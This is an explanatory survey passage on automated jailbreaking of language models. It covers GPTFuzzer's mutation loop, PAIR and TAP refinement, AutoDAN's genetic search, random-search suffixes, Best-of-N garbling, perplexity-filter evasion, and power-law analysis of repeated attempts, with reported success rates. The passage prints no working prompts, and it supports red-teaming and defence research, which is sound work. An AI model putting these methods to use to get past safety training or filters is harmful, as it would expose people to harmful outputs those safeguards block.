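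Software fuzzing makes random changes to a program's input and watches for crashes. Random changes to the characters of a paragraph mostly produce nonsense, so *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to alter the text. Because a chatbot doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer, the method used a small trained classifier to recognise successes.

A handwritten jailbreak motivated this research. It worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 but not on an updated one, until new text was added at the beginning and it worked on both. The update seemed to have trained the model to resist that wording but not close variations of it.

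### GPTFuzzer's loop

The seeds were 77 jailbreak templates that people had posted online. A template sets a scene and leaves a blank for the question. For the bookshop's chatbot, it would be a paragraph with a blank for the novel's title, so it could be reused for any book in the shop.

In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template from the pool and has ChatGPT alter it. It then puts a harmful question in the blank, sends the result to the target model, and passes the reply to the judge. GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool if the judge finds forbidden content in the reply, even content surrounded by warnings, and discards it otherwise. The rounds continue until the queries run out.

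ChatGPT alters templates in five ways, which Yu and colleagues call operators:

- *Generate* writes a new template in the same style but with a different scenario.
- *Crossover* merges two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds new text at the start.
- *Shorten* condenses the template.
- *Rephrase* keeps the meaning and changes the wording.

Because ChatGPT samples its output at random, the same operator can turn one seed into many different templates.

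### Choosing which template to alter

Some templates are far better starting points than others, but the fuzzer has to spend queries to find out which. A standard way to handle this is to give each seed the score

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward the seed has earned so far, $n$ is the number of times the fuzzer has picked it, $N$ is the total number of rounds, and $c$ is a constant. The fuzzer picks the seed with the highest score. The first term favours seeds that have done well, and the second favours seeds that it has hardly tried.

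Suppose that after 21 rounds, with $c = 0.5$, one seed has an average reward of 0.6 from 20 tries and another has 0.3 from a single try. The first scores $0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87$ and the second scores $0.3 + 0.87 = 1.17$, so the fuzzer picks the second, even though its average is lower. If that try earns no reward, the second seed's average drops to 0.15 and its score to just under 0.87, slightly below the first seed's, so the fuzzer goes back to the first.

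Yu and colleagues worried that the search could still get stuck under this rule. The rule selects seeds that succeed early, and their descendants, more often, so the pool fills up with variations on one idea. They arranged the templates in a tree, with each new template below the one it came from. An ordinary tree search starts at the top, moves to the highest-scoring template at each level, and stops when it reaches one with no descendants.

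This has two drawbacks of its own. The search never picks a template that already has descendants, although such a template may have more to give, and it can still concentrate on one family. To correct the first, the researchers added a fixed probability of stopping early at each level. To correct the second, they reduced the reward for success according to the length $L$ of the path down the tree:

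$$r' = \max(r - \alpha L,\ \beta).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\beta$ is the minimum reward, so a success deep in the tree still earns some reward.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template from the tree search worked on 60 percent of questions. Choosing seeds by the plain score gave 55 percent, choosing them at random 37 percent, and taking them in turn 29 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from using past rewards. The tree added five questions out of a hundred, which could be due to chance. Using all five operators also worked better than using any one alone, with single operators giving between 23 percent (shorten) and 47 percent (crossover).

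### What the fuzzer added to human templates

Yu and colleagues first tried the 77 original templates on 100 harmful questions. Against ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, at least one template worked on every question and the best template worked on 99, which left little room for a fuzzer to improve the results. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more resistant. Only 54 questions had any template that worked, the best template worked on 20 questions, and 47 templates worked on none.

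The researchers then ran GPTFuzzer on the remaining 46 questions, with up to 500 queries for each. They compared four sets of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| Only those that had worked on some question | 45 | 106 |
| The five best | 46 | 22 |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

The 22 queries in the third row don't include the 7,700 queries to Llama-2 used to find the five best templates. The last row is more troubling for a developer, because altered versions of those 47 templates succeeded on almost half of the hardest questions. Someone who tested Llama-2 on a static attack set, a fixed list of known jailbreaks, would have concluded that the original templates were harmless to it. The number of tries may explain some of this, since the fuzzer had up to 500 at each question, compared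 with 77 for all the original templates together.

GPTFuzzer also searched for single templates that would work on many questions. With 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 templates on all 100 questions, the best template worked on 60 questions, and the best five together covered 87. The best human-written template had worked on 20, and the best five had covered 47. As with the most successful GCG suffixes, the researchers chose the best templates using the same questions they reported scores on, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

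The transfer test avoided that problem. Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, and kept only templates that worked at least once on all three. They then tried the best five on 100 new questions and nine more models. At least one of the five worked for about 80 percent of the questions on Llama-2-70B-Chat, 90 percent on Claude 2, 95 percent on PaLM-2, and just over 60 percent on GPT-4 and on Google's Bard.

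On the commercial models, the unaltered human templates came second, ahead of GCG suffixes. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without feedback, and the rewrites did no better than the original. So most of the improvement came from testing variants and keeping the good ones.

The figure for Claude 2 is far higher than the 2.1 percent Zou and colleagues reported for GCG suffixes, which supports the suspicion that their result was due more to the attack than to the model. But it is hard to say how weak Claude 2 was. In the same year, another text-only attack called PAIR failed on every request to Claude 2.1, as did ten popular human templates. The PAIR and GPTFuzzer tests used different requests and judges, and Yu and colleagues tested Claude through its website, so the results are not directly comparable.

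Yu and colleagues list some limits of GPTFuzzer. It depends on human seeds and rarely produces a new kind of attack. It leaves the harmful question unaltered, so a keyword filter could catch it. It also sends so many queries that a provider might notice and block the account.

### PAIR and TAP: rewriting in response to a refusal

GPTFuzzer makes little use of a failed attempt. A failure lowers the seed's average reward, but ChatGPT never sees the refusal when it writes the next variant. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a language model uses the refusal to revise its next prompt.

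Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used one model, the attacker, to get a specific harmful answer out of another, the target. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it doesn't, the attacker receives its own prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes an assessment of what went wrong, and tries again. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The researchers ran 30 of these conversations for each request, of at most three prompts each, so a request could take up to 90 queries.

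With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88 percent of 100 requests to Vicuna-13B, 73 percent to Gemini Pro, 51 percent to GPT-3.5 and 48 percent to GPT-4. Successful attacks took between 10 and 33 queries on average. PAIR almost always failed against the models with the strongest safety training, succeeding on 4 percent of requests to Llama-2, 3 percent to Claude 1 and none to Claude 2.1. In the same comparison, GCG succeeded on 56 percent of requests to Vicuna and 2 percent to Llama-2, using its usual 256,000 evaluations per request. Attackers run those evaluations on their own copy of the model, so they carry less risk of detection than queries to a company's service.

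Prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna worked in 27 percent of attempts on GPT-4, compared with 4 percent for GCG suffixes found on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5 the suffixes did slightly better, at 57 percent against 52 percent for PAIR. This fits Zou and colleagues' explanation that the suffixes transfer well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on its outputs. A persuasive paragraph like PAIR's would depend less on the two models being related.

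*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's separate conversations into a branching search called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those unlikely to work, such as those that have drifted off the subject. TAP sends the rest to the target, scores the replies, and keeps the most promising prompts for the next round.

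TAP succeeded on 90 percent of a set of AdvBench requests to GPT-4, with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60 percent with an average of 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each new part of TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, the success rate fell from 84 to 48 percent. Without the evaluator's pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but TAP needed nearly twice as many queries.

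### AutoDAN: evolution guided by GCG's loss

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer use only the text of the target model's replies, which doesn't always show which of two refused prompts came closer to working. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses readable prompts but measures progress with GCG's token-forcing loss, which requires access to the model's scores but not its gradients.

AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It starts with one handwritten jailbreak from the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family and has a language model rewrite it many times to create a population of prompts. Each prompt's fitness is its negative loss, so the prompts most likely to produce the target phrase are the fittest.

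The search then works at two levels. At the level of sentences, AutoDAN copies the fittest prompts unchanged into the next generation. It draws parents for the remaining places at random, with probability proportional to $e^{S}$, where $S$ is a prompt's fitness. A prompt with a loss of 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one with a loss of 2. Pairs of parents may swap sentences at several points, and the language model rewrites some of the offspring.

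At the word level, AutoDAN scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to reduce noise. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. For example, if prompts with "shop" did better than prompts with "store", "shop" would spread through the population.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 AdvBench requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8 percent of requests, compared with 45.4 percent for GCG and 2.3 percent for the original DAN prompt. When a language model instead judged whether the replies answered the request, AutoDAN's success rate was 65.6 percent.

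Liu and colleagues tested how much the two-level search contributes by adding AutoDAN's components one at a time. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a plain instruction to answer everything scored 27.3 percent. Starting from the DAN prompt raised the score to 41.5 percent, and using a language model for the rewriting raised it to 56.2. Adding the word level, which makes the search two-level, raised it to 60.8. The two largest gains came from a human-written jailbreak and from fluent rewriting, which GPTFuzzer also relies on.

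AutoDAN's prompts transferred well to models with weak safety training. Prompts found on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna-7B 73 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for GCG suffixes. Transfer from Vicuna-7B to Llama-2 was rare for both methods, at 6 percent for AutoDAN and 3 percent for GCG.

For these results, Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. They acknowledge that the genetic search does poorly on Llama-2 with a strong system prompt, and they compare this to a vanishing gradient. Presumably none of the variants then makes the target phrase likely enough to guide selection well.

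### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}\right)^{1/n}.$$

We can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. The opening "Once upon a", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98, has a perplexity of about 1.3. If each token had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000.

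A perplexity filter rejects any input whose perplexity is above some threshold. GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the loss, so they rarely follow naturally from one another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its prompts for Llama-2 had an average perplexity of about 1,030, measured with GPT-2. AutoDAN's prompts averaged 54, and the original DAN prompt had a perplexity of 23. When the researchers added a filter, GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 45 percent to zero, while AutoDAN's did not change. The filter doesn't measure whether the meaning is harmful, so a fluent paragraph containing a harmful request can pass.

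Liu and colleagues concluded that readable prompts are the better way past such a filter, but they had not adapted GCG to it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) required every attack to pass the same filter and allowed each to be adapted to it.

Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from the one before it by counting pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text:

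$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair occurs. Looking up a count is cheap, the result doesn't depend on which chatbot is under attack, and a person can see exactly which pairs were unusual. The filter computes perplexity over every stretch of eight tokens and rejects the input if any stretch exceeds 38,276. The researchers chose this very lenient threshold so that 99.9 percent of normal text would pass.

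The filter stopped nearly all the original GCG suffixes. It also stopped a second gibberish attack, which replaces tokens at random and keeps the changes that lower the loss. Boreiko and colleagues then altered each attack to consider only candidates that would pass the filter. They tested the adapted attacks on 300 HarmBench requests to ten open models, all with Llama-2's protective system prompt. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

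| Model | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 96 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 91 | 50 | 27 |
| Vicuna-13B | 60 | 95 | 55 | 17 |
| Average of all ten models | 24 | 82 | 19 | 13 |

GCG lost only 4 points on average when adapted to the filter, and random search lost 7. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks which optimise individual tokens beat readable attacks even under conditions that favour readable text. The evidence is very strong for random search but rather weak for GCG, which did worse than AutoDAN on four of the ten models. Random search also wrapped the request in a template, so its prompts mixed readable text with optimised tokens.

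Even without the filter, AutoDAN succeeded on only 1 percent of requests to Llama-2-7B in this study, compared with the 61 percent Liu and colleagues had reported. The requests and the judge were different, but the system prompt is the most likely reason for the gap, given the weakness they had described. GCG succeeded on 36 percent under the same conditions, so the system prompt seems to have hurt it much less.

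A stricter filter would stop more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95 percent of normal text would pass, random search struggled to exceed a 25 percent success rate on Llama-2-7B. But rejecting one ordinary text in twenty would annoy many users. Even the lenient filter rejected 0.3 percent of the HarmBench requests in English, 29 percent of the same requests in German and 69 percent in Finnish, because its word pairs came mostly from English.

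The team also tried filters that measure perplexity with Llama-2 itself. An adapted random search got past these just as often, on 62 percent of 50 requests, but needed more than four times as much computation. An attacker with less computing power might have given up, and the defender might then have believed that the filters gave real protection.

### Mutation attacks in 2026

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 methods on HarmBench requests with at most 25 queries each, because real services limit how often a user can try. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all succeeded between 67 and 76 percent of the time. On Llama-3-8B, TAP succeeded 48.5 percent of the time, PAIR 29.5 percent, GPTFuzzer 3 percent and AutoDAN zero. An attacker that writes prompts for the particular request seems to help a great deal when queries are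 scarce and the model is well defended. GCG, which normally uses far more evaluations, succeeded 3 percent of the time or less on every model.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Boreiko and colleagues measured a 2 percent success rate for PAIR on Llama-3-8B, using a protective system prompt and a different judge.

Chen and colleagues also present a fuzzer that mainly changes the parts of a prompt that do most to provoke a refusal. It finds those parts with a separate open model, since models largely refuse the same prompts. Its success rate was 88 percent on Llama-3-8B within 25 queries and 84 percent on GPT-4o. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead fuzzes the chat template, which is the set of role labels and markers that software puts around the user's words. It reported an average success rate of 98.2 percent on twelve open models.

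GPTFuzzer often applies one mutation on top of another, which raises the question of whether the mutations strengthen each other. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple disguises, such as translating a request or setting it in a story, on 520 AdvBench requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model, chosen partly because newer systems might have blocked everything. Each request went through the first change, then the second, and then to the target, without feedback.

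Most disguises used alone had average success rates of 7 to 15 percent, depending on the model, but fictional scenarios reached 47 to 70 percent. Pairs of disguises usually did no better. Some pairs failed because the first change, such as scrambling characters, left nothing for the second to work on. Others seemed to help only because the second change was strong by itself. For example, adding a fictional scenario to a weak disguise raised its success rate, but the combination did worse than the fictional scenario alone.

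Only 5 to 14 percent of pairs, depending on the model, succeeded more often than either change alone, and no pair did so on all three models. Even these figures may be too high, because Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's success rate only from prompts in which both changes were still recognisable, but used all 520 prompts for single changes. With 132 pairs, a few would also beat both single changes by chance. The finding agrees with GPTFuzzer's failed rewriting test, in which changes made without feedback did not help.

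In the most recent study, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) checked the safety claims that Anthropic and OpenAI had published about two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They made 1,836 variants of 97 harmful requests through small edits, such as swapping in a synonym, adding or deleting an adjective, paraphrasing, or naming a different social group. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original requests.

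Three automatic classifiers voted on the replies and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but answered a variant. People then reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19 as failures. In 159 cases, the edit had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. In most of the others, the model hadn't really complied. The 19 failures came from about 3,400 replies to variants of refused requests, or roughly one in 180. They involved 11 of the 167 model-request pairs that the researchers could test.

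The false alarms occur because mutation can remove a prompt's harmful intent, a problem that could affect any mutation attack. In a random sample of 150 variants, 89 percent had kept their harmful intent, but only 28 percent of the flagged cases had. A good model answers the variants that have become harmless and refuses the rest, so the harmless ones are overrepresented among the apparent successes. A fuzzer that relied on its judge's verdicts would add them to its pool and mutate them further.

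The 19 failures don't show that these models would withstand GPTFuzzer or TAP. Moshood and colleagues generated all their variants before seeing any of the models' replies, so this was much closer to an average-case test than to a search for the worst case. People also checked only the replies that the classifiers had flagged, so they may have missed failures among the others. Even so, small edits not aimed at either model undid some refusals, and an attacker with feedback could have kept those 19 variants and altered them again.

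## Random search and repeated sampling: attacks without gradients

Random search computes no gradients, yet it did best in the comparison that applied the same perplexity filter to every attack. Best-of-N jailbreaking is a simpler method that randomly alters a request and sends it to the model. If the model refuses, the method starts again from the original request, using no information from earlier attempts. Both methods jailbroke commercial models that had mostly withstood GCG suffixes.

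### Keeping the changes that help

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, put each harmful request into a handwritten template and added a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, their program replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and runs the model again. It looks at a single number, the log probability that the reply begins with a chosen compliant token such as "Sure". If $s$ is the current suffix, $s'$ the altered one and $y_1$ the chosen token, the program keeps $s'$ only if

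$$\log p(y_1 \mid x, s') > \log p(y_1 \mid x, s).$$

A run can take up to 10,000 steps. The researchers allowed up to ten runs per request, though one was usually enough. For difficult requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

The method needs access to the model's token probabilities but not its weights. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough. It also returned slightly different probabilities for identical queries. This sometimes gave the search a misleading signal, but the search still mostly succeeded.

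The test set was 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | Search started from easier requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not needed | not needed |
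| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | not reported | 96 |

Every success on the Llama models depended on the search, while the template alone was sufficient for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests to Gemma-7B, which had resisted nearly every transferred GCG suffix, so those earlier failures were weak evidence that the model was robust. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect score from GPT-4 doesn't always mean the reply would be useful to an attacker. They searched for a new suffix for each request and model.

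### Different models fell to different approaches

The same template and random search together succeeded on only 12 percent of requests to R2D2, a model trained to refuse requests that carried GCG suffixes. A prompt with a different structure, which included an example of compliance, succeeded on 90 percent by itself and on 100 percent with random search, though it worked less well on Llama-2. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse the layout it saw in training, a request followed by a suffix, and was still vulnerable to other layouts.

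GPT-4o refused every request in the standard template, and adding random search helped little. After the researchers rewrote the template for that model, the new template worked on 72 percent of requests, and adding random search raised the rate to 100 percent.

Anthropic didn't publish output probabilities for its Claude models, so nobody could run the search on them. Instead, the researchers tried suffixes they had found on GPT-4. With repeated tries, these succeeded on between 96 and 100 percent of requests to four Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on none of the requests to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. A different attack, which relied on a feature of Anthropic's interface at the time, reached 100 percent on all six models. It took up to 100 tries per request on Claude 2.1, and GPT-4 misclassified some of that model's safe replies as harmful, with a false positive rate of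 around 20 percent.

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single approach worked well enough on every model. Claude 3 Opus is the clearest example, since it would have looked perfectly robust if tested only with the transferred suffixes. Tramèr and colleagues reached the same conclusion about image classifiers in 2020. This conclusion is the main argument for testing defences with adaptive attacks.

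### How much the gradient contributes

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) also removed the handwritten template. Its method, RAILS, starts from random tokens. At each step it tries 1,024 random replacements, measures the loss for each and continues from the best. This is close to GCG, except that GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements.

The researchers compared a basic version of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B, giving each a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations. RAILS succeeded on 42 ± 4 percent of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5 percent. In an earlier prompt injection test by Hofer and colleagues, random proposals did slightly better than gradient-guided ones. Both comparisons used small models and large budgets, so the gradient may still save time when evaluations are limited. But at the budget GCG normally uses, most of its success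 seems to come from checking many candidates exactly, and random candidates do about as well.

The full version of RAILS reached 80 percent in the same test. It uses a stricter loss that heavily penalises a suffix as soon as the model's most likely output departs from the target phrase, but removing this loss lowered the result by only 3 points. Most of the gain came from how the final suffix is chosen. RAILS saves every candidate it evaluates and picks 100 of them at the end, half for their low loss and half from different times in the run. It then generates full replies from the model they were optimised on and uses a classifier to pick out the suffixes that worked.

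GCG's run ended with one suffix and no such selection, so the difference between 80 and 45 percent is weak evidence about how the two searches compare. It is stronger evidence about the token-forcing loss, because the run had produced suffixes that worked, but the one with the lowest loss often wasn't among them, as Huang and colleagues had suspected.

Working without gradients has another advantage. A gradient ensemble like the one Zou and colleagues used needs models with the same vocabulary, whereas RAILS only needs a loss from each model and can combine models that split text into tokens differently. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once and tried up to 20 of them per request on three commercial ones. The success rates, in percent, were:

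| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 alone | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GCG transfer, for comparison | 53.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

The paper's headline figures are the best in each column, so they come from two different ensembles. RAILS clearly transferred better than GCG to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is weak. RAILS's best result there is 2.5 percentage points above GCG's, which would be a difference of one request if the test set had 41 requests, as the percentages suggest. The ensemble that did best on the other two models did worse than GCG on GPT-4 Turbo.

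### Best-of-N: sampling without learning

Random search still needs output probabilities, but the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses only the text of the model's replies. A program slightly garbles a harmful request by scrambling some letters, capitalising others at random and swapping a few for neighbouring characters, so that a person can still read it. The program sends the result to the model and has GPT-4o judge the reply. If the reply is a refusal, the program garbles the original request afresh and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

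The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every reply that GPT-4o had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41 percent within 100 garbled attempts, and 78 percent within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50 percent within 100 attempts and 89 percent within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Google's optional safety filter turned off, answered none of the plain requests and half of them within 10,000 attempts. A version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that interferes with the internal activity behind harmful replies, answered 52 percent. The method also worked on spoken requests and pictures of text, after random changes to features such as pitch and font.

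Part of this success comes from randomness in the model's output. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. An attacker can send the same words repeatedly and get different replies. Hughes and colleagues tried this with the unaltered requests. Over 500 attempts, garbling succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original text, depending on the model, so the changes to the text mattered. They also mattered at temperature zero, where the model nearly always gives the same reply to the same input, though the final success rates were 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at the normal setting.

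The researchers found no pattern in the garbling that separated successful prompts from failures, and a successful prompt often failed when they sent it again. When resent, these prompts worked again 46 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 percent on GPT-4o and 15 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. GCG looks for a string that works reliably, but a Best-of-N attacker needs only one harmful reply.

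### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt at a request has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. After 3,000 attempts, the probability is 95 percent. A tester who tried such a request 100 times would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only refusals.

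For a single request, then, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially. But Hughes and colleagues found a much slower curve when they averaged over all their requests. For most models, the overall success rate roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always reduces this quantity by the same factor, whereas an exponential would soon bring it almost to zero.

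For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41 percent after 100 attempts. If every request had been equally hard, each attempt would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of success, and the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts would have been $0.59^{100}$, or about $10^{-23}$. The actual share was 22 percent.

### Why the average follows a different curve

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each request followed its own exponential. The slow curve appears only in the average, because requests differ so much in difficulty.

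An example with two novels shows why. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gives away the ending of one novel in 1 attempt out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 10,000. After 100 attempts at each, the customer almost certainly has the first ending but has only about a 1 percent chance of having the second. The average success rate stays near 50 percent until the attempts number in the thousands, then rises again. With many novels of widely varying difficulty, these separate rises merge into one long, gradual climb.

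To get a power law, there have to be enough very hard requests. Let $f(p)$ be the density of requests with success probability $p$, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ for some constant $C$. For large $N$, the share still unbroken is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. By the time an attacker has made $N$ attempts, most requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have given way, so what is left is mainly the requests with $p$ below about $1/N$. The curve measures how many of those there are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this pile-up of hard requests near zero.

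Attack success against Llama 3 was an exception, rising faster than any power law, but this fits the explanation. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

A reliable curve would let a developer estimate the result of a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues predicted success at 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 and were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, usually too low for the most vulnerable models. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted success at 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request, with an average error of 1.7 points. They fitted a smooth distribution to the difficulties of all the requests together, which allows for chances of success too small to detect in 100 attempts.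 A simpler method, which applies the formula for repeated attempts to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 points on average because it assigns zero chance of success to any request with no successes in the first 100 attempts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a power law. He tested small open models, mostly by adding random noise to their numerical inputs instead of garbling the text. The exponent $b$ kept growing as attempts increased, and for one model it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli's alternative, in which very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, predicted success at 10,000 attempts more accurately than Feng and colleagues' distribution did. A growing exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were often too low.

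Another paper from 2026, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of test sets. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's curve. The disagreement matters for extrapolation, but in all these accounts requests differ enormously in difficulty and success keeps rising with the number of attempts.

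### Counting the attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), which reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31 percent for GCG. The first figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98 percent.

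Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. An earlier evaluation, using a different judge, had reported 88 percent on the same requests for Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack. The mildness of the requests weakens the challenge this result poses to more elaborate attacks. Some asked about adult dating apps, and the model had answered 31 percent of the set when asked only once. On AdvBench, Llama-2 had refused every request when the handwritten template was used alone, so the attack's success there came from the search.

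At least for GCG, optimising the prompt improves an attack beyond what extra tries provide. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 46 percent of plain requests when each was sampled 50 times, and to 65 percent when each was sampled 1,000 times. With a suffix from 250 steps of GCG, 50 samples were enough for 79 percent. But of the five attacks tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. The others may have succeeded more through repeated tries than through better wording.

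The rankings of models and attacks can also change with the number of attempts. With one reply per request, GCG succeeded on 20 percent of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37 percent to Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 replies per request, it succeeded on 87 percent for Gemma and 79 percent for Llama. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal when comparing attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random garbling started behind a model trained to write adversarial suffixes but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, garbling had a success rate of 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the trained model.

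Repetition also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 1,000 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time. This is why Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies by hand. Biroli had people review a sample of one model's replies and found that only 14 percent of those flagged by the main automatic judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by a stricter judge.

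### Limits on a deployed model

A company that runs a chatbot can reduce $N$, the number of attempts, by limiting how many requests an account sends per hour, closing accounts that keep sending refused requests, and charging for every query. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker limited to 50 attempts a day has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding on any one day and needs almost three weeks to make 1,000 attempts. That may be enough to deter a casual attacker, and it gives the company time to notice, since ten thousand nearly identical requests from one account should be easy to spot.

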